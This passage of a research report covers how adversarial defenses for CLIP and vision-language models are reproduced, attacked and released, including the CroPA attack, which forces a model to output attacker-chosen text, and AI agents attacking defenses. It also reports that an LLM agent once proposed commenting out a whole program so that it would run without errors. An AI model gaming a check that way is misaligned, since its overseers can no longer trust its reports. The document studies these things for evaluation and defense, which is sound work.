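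Clean accuracy is the easiest figure to compare because measuring it requires no attack. The copy's correction reduced accuracy on clean CIFAR10 images from 85.05% to 55.10%, and on CIFAR100 from 57.22% to 27.68%. Drops this large should be easy to confirm or rule out by comparing them with the original's results.

If the copy matches the published clean accuracy, the tester should run it with the original attack and scoring, even if the scoring is known to be faulty. The tester should correct the scoring only after the copy also matches the published robust accuracy. Otherwise, a lower score could come from either the new code or the new scoring rule.

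The uncertainty about the copy matters more for some of ReACT-CLIP's claims than for others. A small difference between the copy and the original could erase ReACT-CLIP's 2.6-point lead over AOM at 1/255, but it would not explain the 46.5-point lead at 16/255.

### The CroPA study

Mittal, Pandey and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting CroPA*, reran an attack on generative VLMs that Luo and colleagues had published in 2024. CroPA changes an image so that the model outputs a text of the attacker's choice, whatever the user asks about the image. It does this by solving

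$$\min_{\delta_v}\max_{\delta_t}\ L\left(f(x_v+\delta_v,\ x_t+\delta_t),\ T\right)$$

Here $x_v$ is the image, $x_t$ the question in numerical form and $T$ the target text. The loss $L$ is low when the model $f$ is likely to output $T$. The attack adjusts the image to make the target text more likely and the question to make it less likely, so the image has to work against increasingly difficult questions. Afterward, the attacker keeps only the changes to the image. The main baseline, Multi-P, optimizes the image for several questions but leaves the questions unchanged.

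Mittal and colleagues used the original code, settings and random seeds, so their study was a reproduction rather than a rebuild. The code for two of the models, BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP, crashed repeatedly and needed a lot of debugging. Running the attack on 50 images took more than six hours on a 48 GB graphics card. Mittal and colleagues could not reach the original authors, and a GitHub issue about the crashes was still open when they published their study.

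They tested four claims and marked all of them as reproduced.

| Claim | Result of the rerun |
|---|---|
| CroPA works across questions for various target texts | On OpenFlamingo, it beat Multi-P for all six target texts, by 6.7 to 16.1 points |
| It does best for any number of training questions | It stayed ahead of Multi-P as the number increased |
| Its success rate rises with more attack steps | It rose overall but was unstable on individual tasks |
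| It still does best when the user supplies two example images | Its success rate was 66.4%, compared with 57.3% for Multi-P |

The results support CroPA's lead over Multi-P, but the verdicts would mean more if Mittal and colleagues had set a standard for them in advance. For the first claim, they cite success rates above zero on every task. That standard counts captioning with the target text "not sure" as a success for CroPA, even though it succeeded only 0.1% of the time and Multi-P 0.3%. They also don't print the original success rates next to their own, so readers can't see how closely the numbers agree. For the third claim, the original paper had not named the model, so Mittal and colleagues chose OpenFlamingo and may not have repeated the same experiment.

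Mittal and colleagues' tables also contain an apparent error. For the target texts "unknown" and "I am sorry", all 20 figures for CroPA and Multi-P on BLIP-2 match those on OpenFlamingo to four decimals. Two such different models would not produce identical results by chance, so one table probably contains figures from the wrong model. CroPA also beat Multi-P on the other four target texts, so its advantage is probably real. The error is more serious for the improved version of CroPA that they propose, because they measure its gains on BLIP-2 against these figures.

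A rerun must also keep the original definition of success. Luo and colleagues used CroPA to make images on BLIP-2, and the attack succeeded 8% of the time when they tested those images on InstructBLIP. Mittal and colleagues report 51% for the same pair of models, but they counted any wrong answer as a success in this test. If the 8% figure counted only answers with the target text, the two results don't conflict.

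Most reruns of CLIP defenses appear in papers that introduce a competing defense, and these papers seldom try to explain why a result differs from the original. The ICML 2026 re-evaluation tested six defenses against stronger attacks. A study that judged each claim made for a single CLIP defense would provide information that neither kind of paper does.

### A replication plan for ReACT-CLIP

The plan below is for ReACT-CLIP, whose code is public. The tester starts with the released code, then rebuilds the defense and attacks the whole system. The tester should post the plan publicly before running anything.

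| Part of the plan | Choice |
|---|---|
| Published claims | 65.38% clean accuracy; 58.47%, 61.04%, 59.92% and 59.83% under PGD-10 at 1/255, 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255 |
| Additional question | Accuracy against an attacker who knows the defense, at 1/255 and 4/255 |
| Data | All 142,606 images in the 12 datasets for the published claims; 84 random images per dataset for the additional question |
| Tolerance for each average | 0.5 points with the released code; 2 points for a rebuild |
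| Attack for the published claims | PGD-10 on plain CLIP, scored first by the original rule and then by the stricter one |
| Attack for the additional question | 100 steps on the whole system, with gradients averaged over 20 runs of the defense |
| Contact | A list of missing details before the start; results and altered images four weeks before publication |
| Publication | All results, whether or not they match, with the prediction for every image |

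The tolerance of 0.5 points follows from the defense's randomness. Suppose that ReACT-CLIP's noise made every prediction an independent coin flip, which is the worst case. With $n_d$ images in dataset $d$, the standard deviation of the 12-dataset average would be

$$\frac{1}{12}\sqrt{\sum_{d=1}^{12}\frac{1}{4n_d}}\approx 0.18\text{ points}$$

The gap between two runs would then have a standard deviation of about 0.26 points, so a gap above 0.5 would be unusual even in this extreme case. The calculation doesn't cover random choices that affect many images at once. The tester can check for their effect by running the defense with three different seeds.

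A rebuild needs a wider tolerance because the paper leaves out details, but the tolerance should stay below the difference that the claim depends on. At 1/255, ReACT-CLIP leads AOM by 2.6 points, so with a tolerance of 3 points, a rebuild could count as a match even if it did worse than AOM.

The test takes a modest amount of computing. A pass through the image encoder that also computes a gradient takes about three times as long as one that doesn't. PGD-10 therefore takes as long as about 30 ordinary passes per image, and ReACT-CLIP adds 14. Testing every image at four budgets and without an attack takes about 27 million passes. At an assumed speed of 2,000 passes per second, that is just under four hours on one graphics card, or about 11 hours for three seeds.

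Attacking the whole system takes 28,000 encoder passes per image, all with gradients. For 1,008 images and two budgets, this equals about 169 million ordinary passes, or nearly 24 hours at the same speed. The tester should time a few images first, because storing the gradients may force smaller batches. The plan leaves out attacking plain CLIP with PGD-100, which produced images that were easier for all seven defenses in Malik and colleagues' test.

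Contacting the authors early lets them supply the missing ranges and point out mistakes in the setup. Contacting them before publication lets them check the altered images on their own system, as most of the designers did for Tramèr and colleagues. The tester should set a deadline for replies. If the authors don't reply by then, the tester should publish anyway and mention the attempt.

### Four verdicts

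A report on a defense should keep the following verdicts separate, because each requires different evidence.

| Verdict | Evidence required | Question it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Number reproduced | The authors' code, attack and scoring give a result within the tolerance | Whether the attack and scoring were sound |
| Number not reproduced | The result is outside the tolerance after the tester has checked the version, weights, data and clean accuracy | Which team made the mistake |
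| Scoring faulty | Recounting the same predictions by a correct rule changes the score, or the published score is impossible | How the defense does against a stronger attack |
| Defense broken | Altered images within the budget fool the exact defended system nearly every time | Whether an attacker with less knowledge would succeed |

One defense can receive several of these verdicts. Thermometer encoding's published accuracy was reproducible, but a better attack lowered it sharply. Label leakage made DefendCLIP's scoring faulty but did not break the defense itself.

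Calling a defense "broken" also requires a threshold and a description of the attacker. For ReACT-CLIP at 4/255, the tester could decide in advance to use the word only if accuracy falls below 10%. At 35%, the defense would be much weaker against this attacker than the published 61% suggests, but it would still have some effect. Even 0% would not contradict Malik and colleagues' number, which covers only attackers who don't know about the defense.

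If the attack fails, the verdict should be only that the tester found no break.

Before calling a defense broken because an attack beat a rebuilt copy, the tester should show that the copy matches the published results or that the altered images also fool the original system. Carlini and colleagues similarly warn that some implementations in AutoAdvExBench, their benchmark of defenses, may be simplified or have poor settings, so a successful attack on one is not a definitive break of the published defense.

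### Who checks defenses, and why few people do

Researchers designing competing defenses do much of the retesting, because they need results for older defenses to compare with their own. Malik and colleagues retested ten older defenses. Designers have to get the older code to run, but they gain little from finding the settings that suit it best.

Researchers who specialize in attacks have stronger methods but little reason to test one defense at a time, because, according to Carlini and colleagues, the academic community doesn't usually regard breaking a single defense as a research contribution. Published attack papers therefore tend to cover many defenses and look for new ways they fail. This has produced convincing studies, and Carlini and colleagues count more than thirty peer-reviewed defenses that later work showed to be ineffective. But a new defense may have to wait to be tested until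 someone has collected enough others for a paper.

Reproducing results also takes a lot of time. Olszewski and colleagues spent more than eight person-years on their study of machine-learning papers at security conferences. Researchers who only confirm a result may have trouble publishing their work, which may be part of why Mittal and colleagues devote much of their paper to improving CroPA.

Reproducibility challenges make independent reproductions easier to publish. The best known, the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, invites teams to test the claims of published papers and arranges peer review for their reports. Teams choose which papers to test, so a particular defense may go unchecked.

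Public leaderboards provide more regular tests. RobustBench runs AutoAttack on image classifiers, offers many of their weights for download, and lists a lower score if someone finds a better attack. Its tests take little compute because it generally accepts only models with usable gradients, no randomness and no optimization at inference time. A fine-tuned encoder such as FARE would fit these rules much better than TTC, which uses randomness and optimization, or ReACT-CLIP, which adds random noise.

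CLIP test-time defenses don't seem to have a comparable leaderboard, which would explain why each team reruns the older defenses itself. Such a leaderboard would have to run each defense's code and average the results over the defense's random choices. It would also need to accept altered images from outside attackers and rescore the defense on them, because AutoAttack alone would not be enough.

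### What language models can check

Heye, Kindermann and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs*, tried to automate part of artifact committees' work. They gave a language-model agent a paper and its code, and let it run commands in an isolated container until the program ran or the agent had nothing left to try. They compared the results with Olszewski and colleagues' records of which code had run.

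The agent tried 311 artifacts and set up 23 (28%) of the 82 that had run for Olszewski and colleagues. It also reported success on 46 that had not run for them, though some of these reports may be wrong. During development, the agent once proposed commenting out an entire program so that it would finish without errors, so Heye and colleagues changed the instructions to prevent this. A stricter test for a defense would require the program to return the known clean accuracy of plain CLIP.

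A second tool was meant to save time by reading each paper and its instructions and rejecting code that was unlikely to run. It rejected only six of 130 papers, and the code for three of those had run. Heye and colleagues emphasize that the tool kept 95% of the papers with working code, but it also kept nearly all the papers without working code.

Together, the two tools correctly predicted whether the code would run for about 72% of 126 papers. Always predicting failure would have been slightly more accurate, because the code for 74% of those papers did not run. Heye and colleagues write that the tools wrongly rejected about 7% of the papers, but the results in their table imply 19%.

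These figures come from small, older models. The agent used GPT-4o-mini, in a container without special hardware or a graphical desktop, and the screening tool used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Newer models would probably do better. But the agent tested only whether the code ran and did not compare its output with the published results. Heye and colleagues also built a tool that looks for common mistakes in a study's design. It detected seven kinds of mistake with at least 90% accuracy, but they had only about 20 papers to test it on.

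AutoAdvExBench tests the harder task of attacking a defense. An AI agent receives the defense's paper and working code and has to produce altered images. As of March 2025, an agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a 75% success rate on 24 simplified defenses from a self-study course, but only 13% on real research code. An agent using a stronger model had the best result on the real code, 21%, though it succeeded on only 54% of the simplified defenses.

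The gap suggests that understanding messy research code was a large part of the difficulty. Giving the agents a published paper that explained how to break the defense did not help significantly. These scores are more than a year old and come from models that developers have since replaced, so they are weak evidence of what current agents can do.

An agent's successful attack is easy to verify, however the agent found the altered images. The tester checks that the images stay within the perturbation budget, runs them through the unmodified defense and counts the wrong answers.

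## What to release with a defense, and what to withhold

A team that rebuilds a defense from its paper spends much of its time looking for details the authors already had, such as a threshold, a prompt or a list of test images. Authors can supply nearly all of these when they publish, and collecting them is easiest while the experiments are still running.

### The contents of a release

The paper should give the commit ID of the code that produced its results, because a plain link to the repository leads to the newest version. Git, the system behind GitHub, computes this ID from the files, so the ID can't later refer to different code.

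A lock file lists the exact version of every library, and a container still works if a library disappears from the internet. Authors should also name the graphics card and driver, which neither the lock file nor the container includes. This would spare testers much of the trouble that Moulton and colleagues had with VeriGauge.

Trained weights need a checksum, a short string that changes if any part of the file does. Readers can use it to detect incomplete downloads and to tell apart models that share a name, such as the different encoders called FARE. For a test-time defense that uses plain CLIP, a link to the original weights and their checksum are enough.

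The data list should have one line per test image, with its ID, label and checksum, so that two teams don't unknowingly test different images. The authors should also write out the finished prompt for every class, in order. A template such as "a photo of a {}" isn't enough, because copies of a dataset can use different class names.

The defense should be a single function that takes images and returns class scores. If a script mixes the defense with data loading and scoring, a tester has to extract the defense before attacking it and may leave out a step. The function should let gradients through wherever possible and keep any step that blocks them, such as rounding, in a separate function that a tester can replace. It should also return internal measurements, such as ReACT-CLIP's detection score, and draw fresh random noise unless the tester sets a seed.

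The attack scripts should cover every attack in the paper, including the adaptive attack and any versions that failed, so that readers can see what each one targeted. In *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) introduced CLBP, a CLIP defense that uses small trained networks to adjust the image features and class prompts, then combines predictions for 32 randomly altered views. They say their attacker had access to the whole system. Under a 100-step attack at 4/255, accuracy on DTD was 10.26% with one view and 47.21% with four.

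The extra views may have made the model more robust, or the attack may have handled their randomness badly. The attack script would show how the attack computed gradients through the views. Liu and colleagues say they release the implementation, training scripts and trained networks under a permissive license, but they don't mention attack scripts.

A tester who has the altered images can confirm that the attack stayed within the budget and run the same images on another copy of the defense. If the copy gives a different score, the attack can't be the cause. Authors should round the images to whole pixel values and save them without lossy compression before computing the published score, because otherwise the saved files may score differently.

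Anyone can recompute the score from the predictions for each image. Logs of an attack's loss at each step show whether the attack was still improving when it stopped. For a trained defense, Hicsonmez and colleagues suggest comparing the number of training steps, the batch size and the number of passes through the data, which can reveal that training used more data than reported.

Each table should come with the command that produces it and a checksum of the weights used. Liu and colleagues report CLBP's accuracy on DTD as 45.98% in one table and 47.34% in another, apparently with the same settings. Three runs with different random views gave accuracies from 47.28% to 47.46%, so the choice of views probably doesn't explain the gap. The tables may come from two separately trained models, and the commands and checksums would show whether they do.

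### A minimum release and a full one

A minimum release lets another team run the defense, attack it, and recalculate the published score. A full release also preserves the original experiments. The storage estimates below are for a defense of CLIP ViT-B/32 tested on Malik and colleagues' 12 datasets at four budgets, with each altered image saved uncompressed at 224 by 224 pixels.

| Item | Minimum release | Full release | Storage for the full release |
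|---|---|---|---|
| Code, commands, prompts and data lists | All | All | Under 0.1 GB |
| Environment | Lock file | Container | 5–10 GB |
| Weights | Any that the authors trained | The same, plus a copy of the original CLIP if its license allows | About 0.6 GB per model |
| Attack scripts | All | All, with failed versions | Under 0.1 GB |
| Altered images | 84 per dataset (0.6 GB in total) | All 142,606 at each budget | 86 GB |
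| Predictions | All | All | Under 0.1 GB |
| Logs | Final settings and results | Loss at every step | Under 0.5 GB |

The minimum release takes 1 to 2 GB, and the full one about 100 GB, nearly all of it altered images. If storage is a problem, the authors can publish the random sample and the exact seeds and scripts for the rest.

As a rough estimate, a team that kept good records could probably prepare the minimum release in two or three days and the full one in one or two weeks. Hicsonmez and colleagues say that most of the time goes into making sure the code installs and gives results consistent with the paper, since coding assistants can now do much of the tidying. The best final check is to have someone who didn't write the code install it on a clean machine and reproduce one row of a table.

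### Archives, licenses and corrections

A repository can change or disappear, and project websites are even less reliable. Nine of the 24 downloads that failed for Rani and Rossow did so because the website's address no longer worked.

Research archives such as Zenodo keep a fixed copy of the code and give it a permanent identifier called a DOI. Zenodo gives each version its own DOI, and a separate DOI always leads to the latest version. The paper should cite the DOI of the version that produced its results.

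Without a license, people can read public code but have no clear right to modify or share it. Permissive licenses such as MIT and Apache 2.0 allow both. If the code, weights and altered images have different terms, the authors should state the terms for each. They should also check the licenses of any code they borrowed. The terms should let others attack the defense and publish the results.

After a correction, readers need to know whether the defense changed or only its evaluation. Sabre's successive repairs made it hard to tell which version the paper described. A short status table at the top of the repository would prevent this. Here is an invented example:

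| Version | What changed | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Nothing; this code produced the paper's results | Published score of 46% is wrong because of a scoring error |
| 1.1 | Scoring only | Corrected score is 40%; an outside attack on the whole system at 4/255 later reduced it to 6% |
| 2.0 | The defense has a new detection threshold | The authors' own attack reduced accuracy to 35%; no outside test yet |

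Versions 1.0 and 1.1 contain the same defense, so the outside attack breaks both. Version 2.0 needs its own results, and the authors shouldn't use it to argue that the attack on the earlier version failed. Any change that could alter a prediction should count as a new version of the defense.

The old versions should stay available, since nobody can confirm a break without them. The authors should also add the notice to the archive and to any page that offers the weights, because many users will never look at the repository again.

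### Help to attackers and Kerckhoffs's principle

Some authors worry that publishing a defense tells attackers how to get around it. Cryptographers design systems to stay secure even when attackers know how they work, as long as the key remains secret. This is called Kerckhoffs's principle, after Auguste Kerckhoffs, who set it out for military ciphers in 1883.

Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, accept that secrecy can help, since an attacker must first work out how the system operates. They object to relying on it, because hiding a flaw doesn't remove it and someone else may find it. Secrecy can also give the people who run the system false confidence.

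Kerckhoffs's principle originally concerned a system's design. *Increased security through open source* (2008) discusses whether it should also cover the implementation, which hardly differed from the design in his day. It should for defenses against adversarial examples, because a rounding step or threshold that appears only in the code can determine whether an attack works. A test should therefore assume that the attacker knows these details too.

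In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini and colleagues apply the principle to defenses but allow a small secret if the defender can easily replace it after a leak and an attacker cannot learn it by querying the system. Fresh random noise for each image qualifies, but a fixed random vector added to the model's outputs does not, because an attacker can work it out by comparing the actual outputs with the expected ones.

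Most CLIP defenses have no component that works like a secret key. Their weights don't meet the conditions for one, because replacing them may require training another model, and an attacker can often train a similar model and use it to prepare adversarial images. Plain CLIP's weights are already public.

Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy (2018), in *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks*, propose a defense that applies a transformation based on a secret key, while the rest of the method is public. They report that it worked against most well-known attacks in black-box and gray-box tests, in which the attacker has limited knowledge. Developers can release everything in such a defense except the keys in use, and provide sample keys for testing. Testers should check whether queries reveal a key and whether images crafted for one key also work against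 another. A key is hard to replace if each new one requires retraining the classifier.

A defense lacks much of what makes a cipher safe to publish, even if the defense has a key. For a good cipher with a 128-bit key, cryptographers can estimate how much computation it would take to try all $2^{128}$ keys, and they have studied the known shortcuts for years. Nobody can give a comparable estimate of the work needed to break a typical CLIP defense. *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2018) compares machine learning with traditional computer security and finds that machine learning lacks the provable guarantees of cryptography.

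Defenses are also harder to repair. Security researchers often report a flaw privately and delay publishing it to give the developer time to fix it, a practice called coordinated disclosure. But a broken defense may have no fix. If a company already uses the defense, the authors should warn it first and set a firm publication date. Delaying publication protects no one if the defense isn't in use.

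Kerckhoffs's principle justifies testing a defense against an attacker who knows how it works, though it doesn't guarantee that publishing the defense is harmless. Releasing the code of a weak defense can help someone attack a system that uses it, but it also lets the system's operator discover the weakness and stop relying on the defense.

### Other reasons for withholding

**Harmful test prompts.** Authors who test a generative VLM may have requests and answers that would be dangerous to publish. They can publish an ID, category and judgment for each one, along with all the harmless prompts, and share the dangerous text only with approved researchers. The public can recalculate the success rate from this but can't check whether the judge was right, so some of the approved researchers should label a sample.

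Hicsonmez and colleagues argue that withholding code for commercial secrecy is often self-defeating. If the paper contains enough detail to rebuild the method, withholding the code delays competitors only slightly. Otherwise, nobody can reproduce the work, so the paper has little scientific value. In a common compromise they describe, the company releases the trained weights and the code to run them, sometimes under a restrictive license, but keeps the training code. If the method is a defense, researchers could still run most attacks against it.

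**Licensed data.** A dataset's license may prohibit sharing its images, including altered copies. If the license allows it, the authors can instead publish image IDs, checksums and the change to each pixel. Anyone with lawful access to the dataset can then recreate the altered images, provided the release also specifies how to crop and resize the originals.

Authors who fear that their defense will be broken can get some protection by describing the attacker carefully. Carlini and colleagues say that an attack counts as a break only if it stays within the limits the authors set, such as the perturbation budget. They also point out that a scientific claim must be falsifiable. A robustness claim that has gone unrefuted only because nobody can test it is of little value to users, and other researchers may waste months building on it.

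### Staged and restricted access

Authors who can't publish everything at once can still let others check part of the claim.

| What outsiders get | What they can check | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions and the scoring script | Whether the published score follows from the predictions | The authors could have forged the predictions |
| An online service that returns labels or scores | New images and attacks without gradients | A failed attack says little, and the operator can change the system |
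| A service that also returns gradients | Many attacks on the whole system | Nobody can check that the gradients are correct |
| Code and weights under a private agreement | Nearly everything | The agreement may restrict who can test or publish |

Operators of the online services should show a version number with every answer and keep that version running during the test. The authors should also allow enough queries for attacks such as RayS.

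Hicsonmez and colleagues warn that neither logs nor saved results can fully rule out "lookup cheating", in which a program recovers the right answers from image identifiers instead of classifying the images. They discuss an independent server that would run private code and look for such tricks, but consider it too expensive to be likely soon.

A staged release should happen on a set date without the authors having to remember it. They can deposit the full files in an archive that automatically makes them public after, say, six months. They should publish the files' checksum with the paper so that anyone can later confirm that the released files are the ones the authors deposited.

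### Signed records of experiments

A checksum shows that a file hasn't changed, but not that running it produced the numbers in the paper. The signed records that Keita and Homan want conferences to require would supply evidence of this link. They call the property experiment nonrepudiation, because authors couldn't later deny what their computation produced. Their tool, K-Veritas, works as follows:

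1. The author adds a short prefix to the usual command.
2. While the command runs, K-Veritas records its output and samples processor, memory and graphics card use every second. It also computes fingerprints of the source files before and after the run.
3. It combines everything into one 64-character fingerprint and sends only that to an outside service.
4. The service signs the fingerprint with a private key that the author never has.
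5. Anyone can verify the signed report. Changing a single number in it invalidates the signature.

The data never leaves the author's computer. In one public record, the author withheld 50 data files, but the signed report still covers their fingerprints. This approach would suit a defense tested on licensed images. For companies, Keita and Homan suggest a basic level of disclosure that includes only the final results, times, software versions and random seeds.

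K-Veritas also registers every run made through it, including failed ones, which makes it harder to report only the best of many attempts, though authors can still make extra runs without the tool. The hardware measurements are most useful for long jobs. A training run of nearly two and a half hours produced 7,200 samples, while a 1.8-second evaluation produced eight, too few to judge whether the measurements were consistent with real computation. An hours-long attack on a CLIP defense would therefore leave much more evidence than a quick rescoring.

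The signature protects the record after K-Veritas creates it. The service receives only a fingerprint, so it can't verify that the recorded numbers are true, and the recording happens on a computer the author controls. Keita and Homan acknowledge that a modified operating system could give the tool false measurements. They argue that cheating would still become harder, because inventing a result currently takes only a text editor.

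Keita and Homan propose starting with voluntary records and a badge, and estimate that a requirement would take three to eight years. The public registry held 43 records when they wrote the paper. One objection is that a single signing service would have too much power over which results people trust. They suggest using several independent services and letting reviewers accept papers without a record. Since Keita and Homan built the tool, it would be valuable to have someone else try to forge a record.

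### Released code can be unsafe to run

Artifact committees check whether code works but not whether it is safe. Rani and Rossow ran two automatic tools on the 1,388 artifacts with source code in their collection and got 132,431 warnings. Such tools raise many false alarms, so the researchers examined five examples of each of the 50 most widespread types of warning.

| Result of the review | Warnings | Share of 250 |
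|---|---|---|
| False alarm | 138 | 55.2% |
| Unsafe practice with no clear route for an attacker | 102 | 40.8% |
| Plausible risk if someone reuses the code | 10 | 4.0% |

The last two rows add up to the 44.8% that Rani and Rossow call security-relevant. This doesn't mean that nearly half of all artifacts are dangerous, since only 4% of the reviewed warnings had a plausible route for an attacker. These shares also can't be applied to all 132,431 warnings, because the sample gave each common type of warning equal weight.

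The most widespread warning, found in 611 artifacts, was about loading data in a way that can run hidden code. Python's pickle format allows this, and PyTorch's function for loading weights has traditionally used pickle. In one artifact, a program loaded a saved file before verifying its checksum, so any malicious code in the file would have run before the check. A tester should verify a weights file's checksum before opening the file, and should get the checksum from the paper or archive, because anyone who can replace the file may also be able to replace a checksum stored beside it. Authors can avoid much of this problem by using a format such as safetensors, which stores only the numbers and basic information about them.

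Old libraries may be unsafe to run, but updating them could change a defense's results. The scan found 56,580 possible vulnerabilities in the libraries that 605 artifacts used, and the scanner rated nearly half of them high or critical. The tester should therefore keep the original versions for the reproduction and run them on a separate machine or in a container, without passwords, private files or internet access. The authors can also provide an updated environment for people who want to build on the defense, and report whether the accuracy stays the same.

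Rani and Rossow also built SAFE, which uses a language model to sort the warnings. Its most accurate version, with Claude Sonnet 5, separated false alarms from security-relevant warnings 94.4% of the time, but it recognized only four of the ten plausible risks. With GPT-5.6, it found nine of the ten, although about six of its 15 alerts were wrong. The extra false alarms would probably be worth it for an author checking a release. Checking costs about 19 cents per warning, or around $18 for an artifact with 95 warnings, the average in the study.
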